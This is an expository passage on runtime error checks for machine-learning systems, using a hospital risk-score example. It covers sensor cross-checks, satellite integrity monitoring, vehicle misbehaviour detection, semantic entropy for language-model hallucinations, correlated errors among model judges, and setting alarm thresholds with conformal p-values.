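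Very small shifts may not need an alarm. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) trains a network to detect when a camera and a lidar are no longer aligned. The training data leave a gap between errors counted as acceptable and errors counted as faults, because examples on either side of a single boundary would be almost identical. The researchers also add small errors to well-aligned data to test whether the network raises false alarms.

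### When both sources fail together

Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both. If p is the failure rate of each sensor and β the share of failures that are common to both, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about once in 900 uses. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes a joint failure almost 11 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

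Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps. All three would fail together about once in 1,000 uses, because the shared weakness alone causes failures that often. Reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth helps much more, because two sensors would then fail together about once in 5,000 uses.

When both readings are wrong, the cross-check misses the failure only if they are wrong in the same way. It still catches the failure if one sensor sticks at 60 and the other at 120. But shared causes often produce matching errors. A software update might delay both heart-rate readings by ten minutes, or two database fields might contain copies of one measurement. Before relying on a cross-check, the hospital should trace both values back to the devices, clocks and programs that produced them.

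The argument for letting MCAS continue with one sensor also depends on the two sensors failing independently. A workshop that miscalibrated one sensor could miscalibrate the other. The FAA addressed this risk by requiring airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and by adding an independent final check to the repair instructions.

### Satellite navigation

Aircraft receivers have long used cross-checks to detect faulty satellite signals. A receiver uses its estimated distance from each satellite to calculate four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites give four equations, which normally have a solution even if one signal is wrong. A fifth satellite adds an equation that will usually conflict with the others if a signal is faulty. *Land mobile satellite channel model for autonomous GPS positioning estimation* (2019) gives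 five satellites as the minimum for detecting a fault and six for excluding the faulty satellite. The satellites must also be well spread across the sky, so the check is not always available.

This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes two main forms. One examines the residuals, which are the differences between the measured distances and those implied by the calculated position. The other, solution separation, recalculates the position without some satellites.

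Suppose the fourth of six satellites has a clock fault. If the receiver leaves out one satellite at a time, the remaining five signals agree only when it leaves out the fourth. As with the two heart-rate sensors, the receiver needs a threshold for how far the positions may differ because of ordinary errors. It also calculates a protection level, a limit that the position error should exceed only with a very small probability. If this limit is too large for safe navigation, the system is unavailable even if no satellite has failed. *Urban Road Safety Prediction* (2022) applies the method to road vehicles in cities, where tall buildings often block or reflect signals.

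Leaving out one satellite at a time works poorly when several have the same fault, because the faulty signals may agree with one another. Advanced RAIM uses more than one constellation, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, and can handle several simultaneous faults. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) treats a fault in one satellite and a fault common to a whole constellation as separate events. For a constellation fault, its method removes every satellite in that constellation and calculates the position from the rest. The hospital could similarly compare results with and without all the data from one laboratory.

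These calculations also depend on the assumed pattern of ordinary errors. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) argues that methods based on a bell curve are inadequate when real errors do not follow one. If large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, a threshold derived from it will produce more false alarms than planned.

### Messages between vehicles

Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed to others nearby. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but a correctly signed message can still contain a wrong position. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) distinguishes consistency checks, which typically compare messages from several senders, from plausibility checks, which compare a message with a model such as the laws of motion. A plausibility check works even if most senders are wrong.

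*VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) compares simple plausibility checks on 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds. The range check rejects a sender whose claimed position is too far away for its radio signal to have arrived. The speed check compares the claimed speed with the distance between two successive positions, and the movement check rejects a sender that has barely moved. The table shows how well each check detected five kinds of false position.

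| Reported position | Range check | Speed check | Movement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed point every time | good | poor | good |
| True position plus a fixed offset | weak | poor | useless |
| A new random point every time | good | good | useless |
| True position plus a new random offset | weak | good | useless |
| Correct at first, then frozen | weak | good | good in dense traffic |

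The fixed offset placed each vehicle 292 metres from its true position. Because the offset was the same in every message, it cancelled out when the speed check subtracted one position from the next. In dense traffic where 30% of vehicles sent false positions, only 30% of the movement check's alarms were correct, no better than choosing messages at random. A delta check in the hospital would also miss an analyser that always reads potassium 0.3 mmol/L too high, because the error cancels out except when the check compares a new result with one from the old machine. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) found that offsets were also harder to detect than fixed false values for detectors that learn from data.

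The speed check raised false alarms when cars braked. Suppose a car slows steadily from 15 to 9 metres per second in the second between two messages. It travels 12 metres, so its positions imply a speed of 12 metres per second, while the latest message gives 9. The difference of 3 exceeds 2.5 metres per second, the strictest limit that van der Heijden and colleagues tested. A looser limit avoids this alarm but lets larger false movements pass.

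The range check has a similar problem because radio range varies with the surroundings. In *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019), each vehicle sets its limits using the distances at which neighbouring vehicles have appeared. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) checks claimed positions against both the radio range and a distance estimated from the received signal. It drops messages that fail but does not lower the sender's trust score, because noisy estimates had lowered the scores of honest vehicles in an earlier version. The check cannot test forwarded messages, since the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

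Vehicles can also compare what they observe. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) divides the road into a grid and calculates which cells each vehicle can see. If a vehicle reports an object in a cell it could not have seen, the position it gives for itself or for the object may be wrong. If two vehicles can see the same cell and only one reports it as occupied, their reports conflict. The method treats a vehicle that contradicts several others as less reliable than one that contradicts a single vehicle. This is reasonable only if the others did not get their information from the same source.

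### Cameras, lidar and radar

Automated vehicles often combine data from several kinds of sensor, but combining data is different from checking it. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that camera and lidar faults injected into Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines both sensors, still caused safety violations.

When a camera and a radar disagree, the vehicle also has to decide which one to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes, as an optional extension, using the recent past as a third source. A model would predict the current scene from earlier ones and the vehicle's own motion, and the sensor whose reading was further from the prediction would be more likely to be wrong.

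Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera and a lidar agree without injected faults. They ran one detection model on camera images and another on lidar data, then checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each model found. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both models would have missed if their misses were independent.

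| Distance | Found by both | Found by one | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| all | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The two models missed the same 31.2% of objects, about one and a half times the share expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains part of the excess, since distant objects are harder for both to detect. But some excess remains within every distance band, perhaps because some objects are partly hidden from both sensors. A cross-check cannot detect these joint misses, because neither model reports an object and so their outputs don't conflict.

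The absolute figures depend on the two detection models, and an object counted as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one enough. When Cao and colleagues used weaker models, the proportions changed but the pattern across object types remained. They counted only missed objects, so the study does not measure how often a sensor reports something that is not there.

Raising an alarm for every disagreement would be impractical, since 31% of the objects were found by only one of the two models. Many of these differences follow from the object's size and shape. The camera model alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a small cone reflects few laser pulses. A useful check would therefore compare each disagreement with the usual rate of disagreement for that type of object at that distance. Even then, the expected pattern would not always hold. When fewer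 than five laser points fell on a cone or pedestrian, the camera model alone found the object in 54% to 67% of cases.

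## Checking outputs against inputs, rules and other outputs

A model can make mistakes even when every input is sound, so the hospital also needs to check the risk score. Suppose the model scores a patient's risk as 0.1 at 10:00, 0.9 at 10:20 and 0.1 again at 10:40, while the vital signs barely change. The format check accepts all three scores because each lies between 0 and 1.

### Four checks and their assumptions

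An output rule is a condition that every correct output must meet. If the model also gave a 12-hour risk, that risk could not exceed the 24-hour risk, because anyone who deteriorates within 12 hours also does so within 24. This rule follows from logic and has no exceptions, but most rules rest on medical knowledge and raise false alarms when a patient is an exception. A rule also misses wrong outputs that satisfy it. For example, a 12-hour risk of 0.02 and a 24-hour risk of 0.05 would pass even if the patient were gravely ill.

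A check on stability over time assumes that the correct answer changes only when the inputs do. The hospital could raise an alarm when a score moves by more than 0.5 within an hour although no vital sign has changed much. Its model always gives the same score for the same record, so some other field must have caused the jump. Perhaps the lactate result was missing at 10:20 and software filled the gap with a default value. But a real, new high lactate result could also raise the score, so the rule has to include blood tests too. The return to 0.1 makes an error more likely, but it comes 20 minutes later, and a nurse may already have responded by then.

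An invariance check changes an input detail that should not affect the output, then runs the model again. It could add 0.01 °C to a patient's temperature or change the bed number. If the risk score moves from 0.1 to 0.9, the model depends on a detail that it should ignore. The check assumes that the detail is irrelevant, but a bed number carries information about risk if the hospital puts its sickest patients in the beds nearest the nurses. Each variation requires another run of the model. The check also can't detect a model that ignores its inputs and gives every patient a risk of 0.1, because that score never changes.

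The hospital can also compare the score with a second model's score. This check relies on the two models rarely making the same mistake. Two risk scores can differ without either being wrong if one model uses information that the other lacks. The ensembles that help to recognise unfamiliar inputs are a weak form of this check because their models learn from the same data.

### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model assertion, a pattern that many output rules follow. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number for how serious an apparent error is, with 0 meaning no alarm. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where an assertion tests that a condition holds at some point in the code.

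The researchers wrote rules to catch errors that developers had already noticed. For example, medical researchers told them that models that classify heart rhythms from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, could switch rapidly between results. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, so the assertion flags a recording if the classification changes and then changes back within 30 seconds. The hospital's score made a similar reversal over 40 minutes.

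Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four tasks and inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each.

| Task | What the assertion flags | Alarms that were real model errors |
|---|---|---|
| TV news | a face whose identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | a change of class and back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Street video | a vehicle that vanishes briefly and returns | 96% |
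| Street video | a vehicle that appears only briefly | 88% |
| Street video and driving | three vehicles that overlap heavily | 100% |
| Driving | a vehicle that the camera and lidar models do not both find | 98% |

Even if all 50 alarms were correct, the true rate could still be about 94%. The TV recordings also had known problems, so the rate may be lower on ordinary footage. Because the researchers inspected only flagged outputs, the percentages do not show how many errors the assertions missed.

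Assertions can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the street video, some of the flagged errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all detections, so a check for low confidence would have missed them. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

Some assertions can also propose a correction, such as the most common value in the surrounding frames. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video model on such corrections, without new human labels, and its accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. The hospital should not let software replace the 0.9 with 0.1 in the same way, because a sudden rise may be real.

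More recent work tries to find the rules automatically. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a search for small sets of functions that check language model outputs. The sets that survived the search contained more tests of internal consistency than the first sets, which mostly tested whether some item was present. When GPT-4.1, an older model, could use the functions as tools, its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on competition mathematics and from 39.0% to 42.9% on programming problems.

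### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Now suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise each patient's record. Few simple rules apply to free text, but software can ask the model the same question several times. Because the wording is partly random, an invented detail may differ from one answer to the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

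Comparing the exact wording would raise too many alarms, because a model can express one fact in many ways. Their method compares meanings:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Software computes the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group.

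Suppose the question is why doctors stopped a patient's blood thinner. Seven answers give a bleed as the reason, two give a planned operation and one gives kidney failure. The semantic entropy is

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

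This simple version counts answers, so it works even if the provider hides the model's word probabilities. A more exact version weights each answer by its probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors to study when given them. A model that summarises a record is given its source, so the hospital would have to measure semantic entropy's performance again for that task.

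The grouping can also be wrong. One model gave a launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put the two answers in separate groups and raised an alarm, although both were right. In a patient summary, "high potassium" and "potassium 6.1" could cause the same problem.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. A patient summary with 30 claims would need at least 90 more answers, plus the comparisons between them.

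Semantic entropy is an invariance check in which the irrelevant change is the random choice of words. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending it to other changes, such as rephrasing the question. The hospital could also shuffle the documents in a record and test whether the summary still gives the same diagnosis.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected such errors by keeping only wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same in 15 further samples. Semantic entropy detected these errors no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

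The figures are low largely because of how the errors were selected. The chosen errors had almost no entropy, while some correct answers varied a little and so looked more suspicious. The results on model size are more informative. In two model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

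How often errors repeat also depends on the subject. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared several checks on a language model's claims about chemistry. The researchers expected the model to give the same wrong formula for a rare molecule in all eight samples, but it did not. On formation energies, the energy needed to form a compound from its elements, a sampling check found 67% of the errors and a rule-based check only 31%. The rule-based check found more errors wherever software could reliably extract the claim from the text.

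### Checking each claim against the record

A patient summary has a source, so software can look for evidence of each claim. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built such a system from language models and a search engine:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way, and software stores them in a searchable database.
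3. For each claim, software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. The language model compares the claim with these facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the system labelled the claim "not supported". Semantic entropy might have missed this error if the model had given the same wrong reason every time.

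Chung and colleagues tested the system on summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and a majority vote or further discussion settled the correct label. For summaries written by a language model, the system's labels matched the settled ones for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

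The system's agreement with the settled labels is not comparable to clinicians' agreement with each other, so it does not support the paper's suggestion that the system is better than the average clinician at checking facts. Two clinicians who each give the correct yes-or-no answer 94% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other only 0.94² + 0.06² = 89% of the time. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician would match about 94% of the settled labels on single claims, more than the system does, and about 92% on sentences, roughly the same as the system. High overall agreement can also hide weak detection of errors, because most statements in these summaries were supported. The system was good at recognising supported statements but often confused contradictions with claims that the record did not mention.

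The check treats the record as true, so it approves a summary that repeats an old misdiagnosis. The check also depends on the search. Agreement improved as the system retrieved more facts, and it was still improving at 50 facts. The same language model wrote the summaries and checked them, so it may have misread a note in the same way both times.

VeriFact does not look for omissions, such as an allergy missing from a summary. To find them, software has to start from the record and check that each required item appears in the summary. Ordinary code can do this well. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) introduced errors into explanations of software security flaws. When the error was a missing intermediate step, fixed checks found 91.5% of the gaps, while a language model given the same checklist found 72.8%. The paper attributes the language model's lower score to fluent text around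 the gaps, which hides them from the model.

Checks written in code are also much faster than checks that compare meanings. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports 100 test runs for each part of a system that checks generated documents. Fixed rules found every missing required condition in under 20 milliseconds on average. Pattern matching found 90% of the missing values and 83% of the invented ones. Checking statements in free text required comparing meanings, which took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

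Code can also catch the handover note with the wrong potassium result, but the rule must match each value in the note to the right laboratory result. For example, both values in "Potassium fell from 6.1 to 4.1 after treatment" are correct, but only 4.1 is the latest.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

Many systems search for documents or call other software, known as tools, before the language model writes. An error at this stage can make a source check useless. If the search returns another patient's discharge letter, every claim in the summary may match the letter and still be wrong. Code should therefore compare each document's patient identifier and date with the request before the model reads the document.

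A tool's result needs a schema, just as a sensor's reading does, with separate codes for an empty result and a failed connection. Software can then compare the model's summary with the result. If a kidney function calculator returned 38 and the summary gives 83, simple code can detect the error. This comparison would not detect that the model had sent the calculator the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, so software also needs to check the tool's inputs against the patient's record.

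The hospital can also restrict what the model may retrieve. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends approving the sources in advance, partly because the system can then refuse more safely when none of them contains the evidence. An approved document can still be out of date, and a citation does not prove that the cited page supports the claim.

### How often models make the same mistake

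Checking an output by repeated sampling or with a second model works only if disagreement indicates an error and agreement indicates a correct answer. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption before language models existed, when they had separate teams write the same program and compared the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which these programs often failed on the same inputs because the teams had misread the same ambiguous instructions or chosen similar designs.

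Language models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, where random choice would give 33%. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but whatever the cause, comparing two models' answers cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer.

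More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If a hospital upgrades both its writing model and its checking model, it may get fewer errors in total, but the checking model may miss a larger share of them.

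Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each decided which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.56. If each of two models errs with probability p, the probability that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048.

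If the errors were independent, it would be 0.0064, about a seventh of that. Hossain and colleagues report that the three models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

If a hospital checked one such model against another, the second would share 60% (0.048/0.08) of the first one's errors, and the comparison would miss them. When the two models agreed, they would still be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. The 95% interval for ρ is 0.42 to 0.68, which corresponds to a shared fraction of errors between 47% and 71%.

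Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.39 = 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time.

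Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed to a medium or high degree on two-thirds of the sentences. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that agreement can be misleading. All 37 models in that study failed the same 160 questions, and in some cases the models agreed with each other because the question was faulty.

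Ambiguity cannot explain every result, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

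### When agreement is informative

Other studies found that agreement between models was a good sign that they were right. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether answers about images meant the same as a reference answer. The majority verdict matched human judgement in 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. When all eleven agreed, their verdict matched human judgement 99.1% of the time. Comparing two answers is probably easier than answering a question and leaves less room for a shared misconception. A hospital that gives its checking model the relevant laboratory results is closer to this setup than one that only asks a second model for its opinion.

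*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models had few errors in common when they checked other systems' work against a list of requirements. The average overlap was 16% for research reports and 21% for programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, tended to be strict and treated optional conditions as requirements. A small overlap does not prove that the models err independently. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models that each err independently 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

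Errors that one model repeats in every sample seem to be less common in other models. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's repeated errors also appeared consistently in a larger model from a different company. This is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly.

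Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, therefore spread the samples over several models. They drew 40 answers to each question, either from one model or equally from each member of a team, and computed the semantic entropy. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% detected errors better than their best member alone. The average gain in AUROC was less than 2% over the best member and about 6% over the median member. Teams were often cheaper too, because some samples came from less expensive models.

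Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate the two sources of doubt by measuring how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers. They treat the gap between the two scores as a warning. Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.98, but their similarity to other models' answers is only 0.40. The doubt measured by repeated sampling is only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, while the gap is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, which is large.

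The method took two answers from each of five small models, so it used no more samples than taking ten answers from one model. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, the gap between models' answers was clearly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The method worked best on questions with a single correct answer. Two good summaries of the same patient may select different facts, so a large gap between whole summaries would be weaker evidence of an error than a large gap between answers to a single question.

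The choice of models matters more than the number of companies they come from. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from one provider. The errors of leading models and small open models were nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right on only 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone. The mixed group did best on a second set of questions, about safety.

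### Checks that do not use a language model

Where code can decide a question, it avoids the misconceptions that language models share. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses small programs to test whether a proposed counterexample disproves a mathematical statement. The median check took 132 milliseconds, and human reviewers found 97.7% of a sample of 177 decisions correct. A language model helped write the programs, so they could contain its mistakes, but people can review a fixed program once and rely on it to behave the same way each time it runs.

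Someone has to decide which requirements code can check, and language models are unreliable at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested them on 73 rules from a system that handles credit. The models agreed on the obvious rules but made the same mistakes on the hard ones, so asking several models did not help. The sample is small and comes from a single system, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

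The hospital's staff should therefore decide for themselves, before the system goes into use, which requirements code can check and which need judgement. Code can check whether the potassium value in a summary matches the laboratory's result. Deciding whether the summary gives enough weight to a patient's slow decline over three days takes judgement, and a second language model that approves the summary may have missed the same decline.

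## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding what happens next

Most checks produce a number, such as a record's distance from the training data or the difference between two heart rates. The hospital has to decide how high this number must be to raise an alarm, and what should happen after an alarm. Both decisions depend on how many bad records there are.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 0.5% of the hospital's 20,000 daily records are bad, and a check catches 90% of the bad records but also flags 5% of the good ones. Each day, the check raises 90 true alarms from the 100 bad records and 995 false alarms from the 19,900 good ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Most are false because bad records are so rare, as with the few children among the adult patients.

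With a higher threshold, the check might catch 60% of the bad records and flag 0.5% of the good ones. Each day it would then raise 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 38% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 40 bad records instead of 10.

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The lower one catches 30 more bad records but raises about 895 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does at least 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, the lower threshold adds 75 hours of work a day, or 2.5 hours for each additional bad record. The hospital might accept that for faults that could hide a patient's deterioration, but not for mistyped ward codes.

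This comparison assumes that nurses respond to every alarm. If they ignored half of the alarms from the lower threshold, they would act on 45 bad records, fewer than the 60 they could find with the higher one.

### Alarm fatigue

Research on intensive care suggests that nurses ignore alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites earlier studies in which devices produced about 820 alarms per patient a day, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80% required no clinical intervention. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning that staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration.

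Other figures look better because they measure whether alarms are valid, not whether they are useful. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. A valid alarm can still be useless, for example when a patient's oxygen level does drop but recovers within seconds. The hospital should therefore count how many alarms led someone to correct a fault.

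According to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms, and staff respond late to alarms and underestimate relevant ones. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, found that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disabled alarms and lost confidence in them. The survey cannot prove that the false alarms caused this behaviour, and all these studies concern bedside devices. But if only 8% of a data check's alarms were real, nurses would have at least as much reason to ignore them.

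### Setting a threshold from good records

The hospital needs examples of bad records to measure how many a check detects, but it can limit false alarms using good records alone. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a method for this. The hospital sets aside calibration data, which are acceptable records that its engineers did not use to build the check, and computes a score for each. For a new record x and n calibration records,

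p(x) = (1 + number of calibration records at least as extreme as x) / (n + 1).

Suppose four of 999 calibration records are at least as extreme as the new record. Then p is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. If the new record comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the five most extreme. An alarm whenever p is 0.005 or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, whatever formula produced the scores.

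About 100 good records a day will have a p-value of 0.005 or lower, so a value that low does not mean that the record has a 99.5% chance of being bad. The method also does not limit how many bad records the check misses. If the scores were random numbers, the false-alarm rate would still be correct, but the check would catch only 0.5% of the bad records.

As *ConfHit* (2026) notes, the calibration records and the new record must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If the hospital collected its calibration data in summer, fevers would be more common in winter records than in that data, and more than 0.5% of good records might raise an alarm. Statisticians have extended the method to covariate shift, but the hospital would have to estimate how much more or less common each kind of record had become.

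Even without drift, the 0.5% limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 999 records, about one set in ten would produce an actual false-alarm rate above 0.8%, or more than 160 false alarms a day instead of 100. With 9,999 records, the corresponding rate is about 0.6%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, although these can miss more bad records.

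The p-values are not independent because they all use the same calibration data. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for many tests still works on average, but Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any odd records, produces too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that its false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to 20.5% when there are three times as many new records as calibration records. Their formula gives about 36% for 20,000 new records and 999 calibration records.

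Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, found that the best score threshold for one type and severity of shift did not necessarily work for others. They propose using the same scores to predict the size of the model's error. A hospital could then attach a warning to a slightly doubtful output and withhold a very doubtful one.

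### From alarms to the risk of the whole system

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues describe how to build checks around a neural network. Developers define the system's requirements, identify the inputs, intermediate results and outputs that could violate them, and build a monitor for each. They then test the monitors, for example on artificially altered data, and keep logs once the system is in use. The paper's example, which the researchers did not test, is a system that diagnoses heart disease from heart recordings, ultrasound and patient records. If the inputs fail a check, a clinician makes the diagnosis instead.

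They did test a related method. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use the alarm rate to estimate how many inputs are bad. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of bad inputs, the expected alarm rate is

t = dp + f(1 − p), so p = (t − f)/(d − f).

Suppose the hospital's check, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, raises 1,255 alarms in a day instead of the usual 1,085. Then the alarm rate t is 0.06275, and the share of bad records p is 0.01275/0.85 = 0.015, or 300 records. A 16% rise in alarms therefore means that bad records have tripled. But the formula works only if the detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed. If drift raised the false-alarm rate to 6%, the formula would give 334 bad records when there were still 100.

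With 1,000 records, chance typically changes the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points, more than the 0.5% the hospital wants to measure. A longer period would include more records, but it involves the same trade-off as for a drift test.

The method then averages the model's accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, weighted by the share of each. One of the researchers' models was right on 91% of wildlife photographs from familiar cameras and 31% of those from other cameras. If 30% of photographs came from other cameras, its overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 73%, although the usual test would still give 91%.

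Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated such changes with five sets of images. Their accuracy estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true values. When few inputs had shifted, the estimates were usually no better than the ordinary test result, which is a drawback for a hospital where 0.5% of records are bad. They also used the best of six detectors for each set of images. One of the six did well on one set but barely better than chance on the other four.

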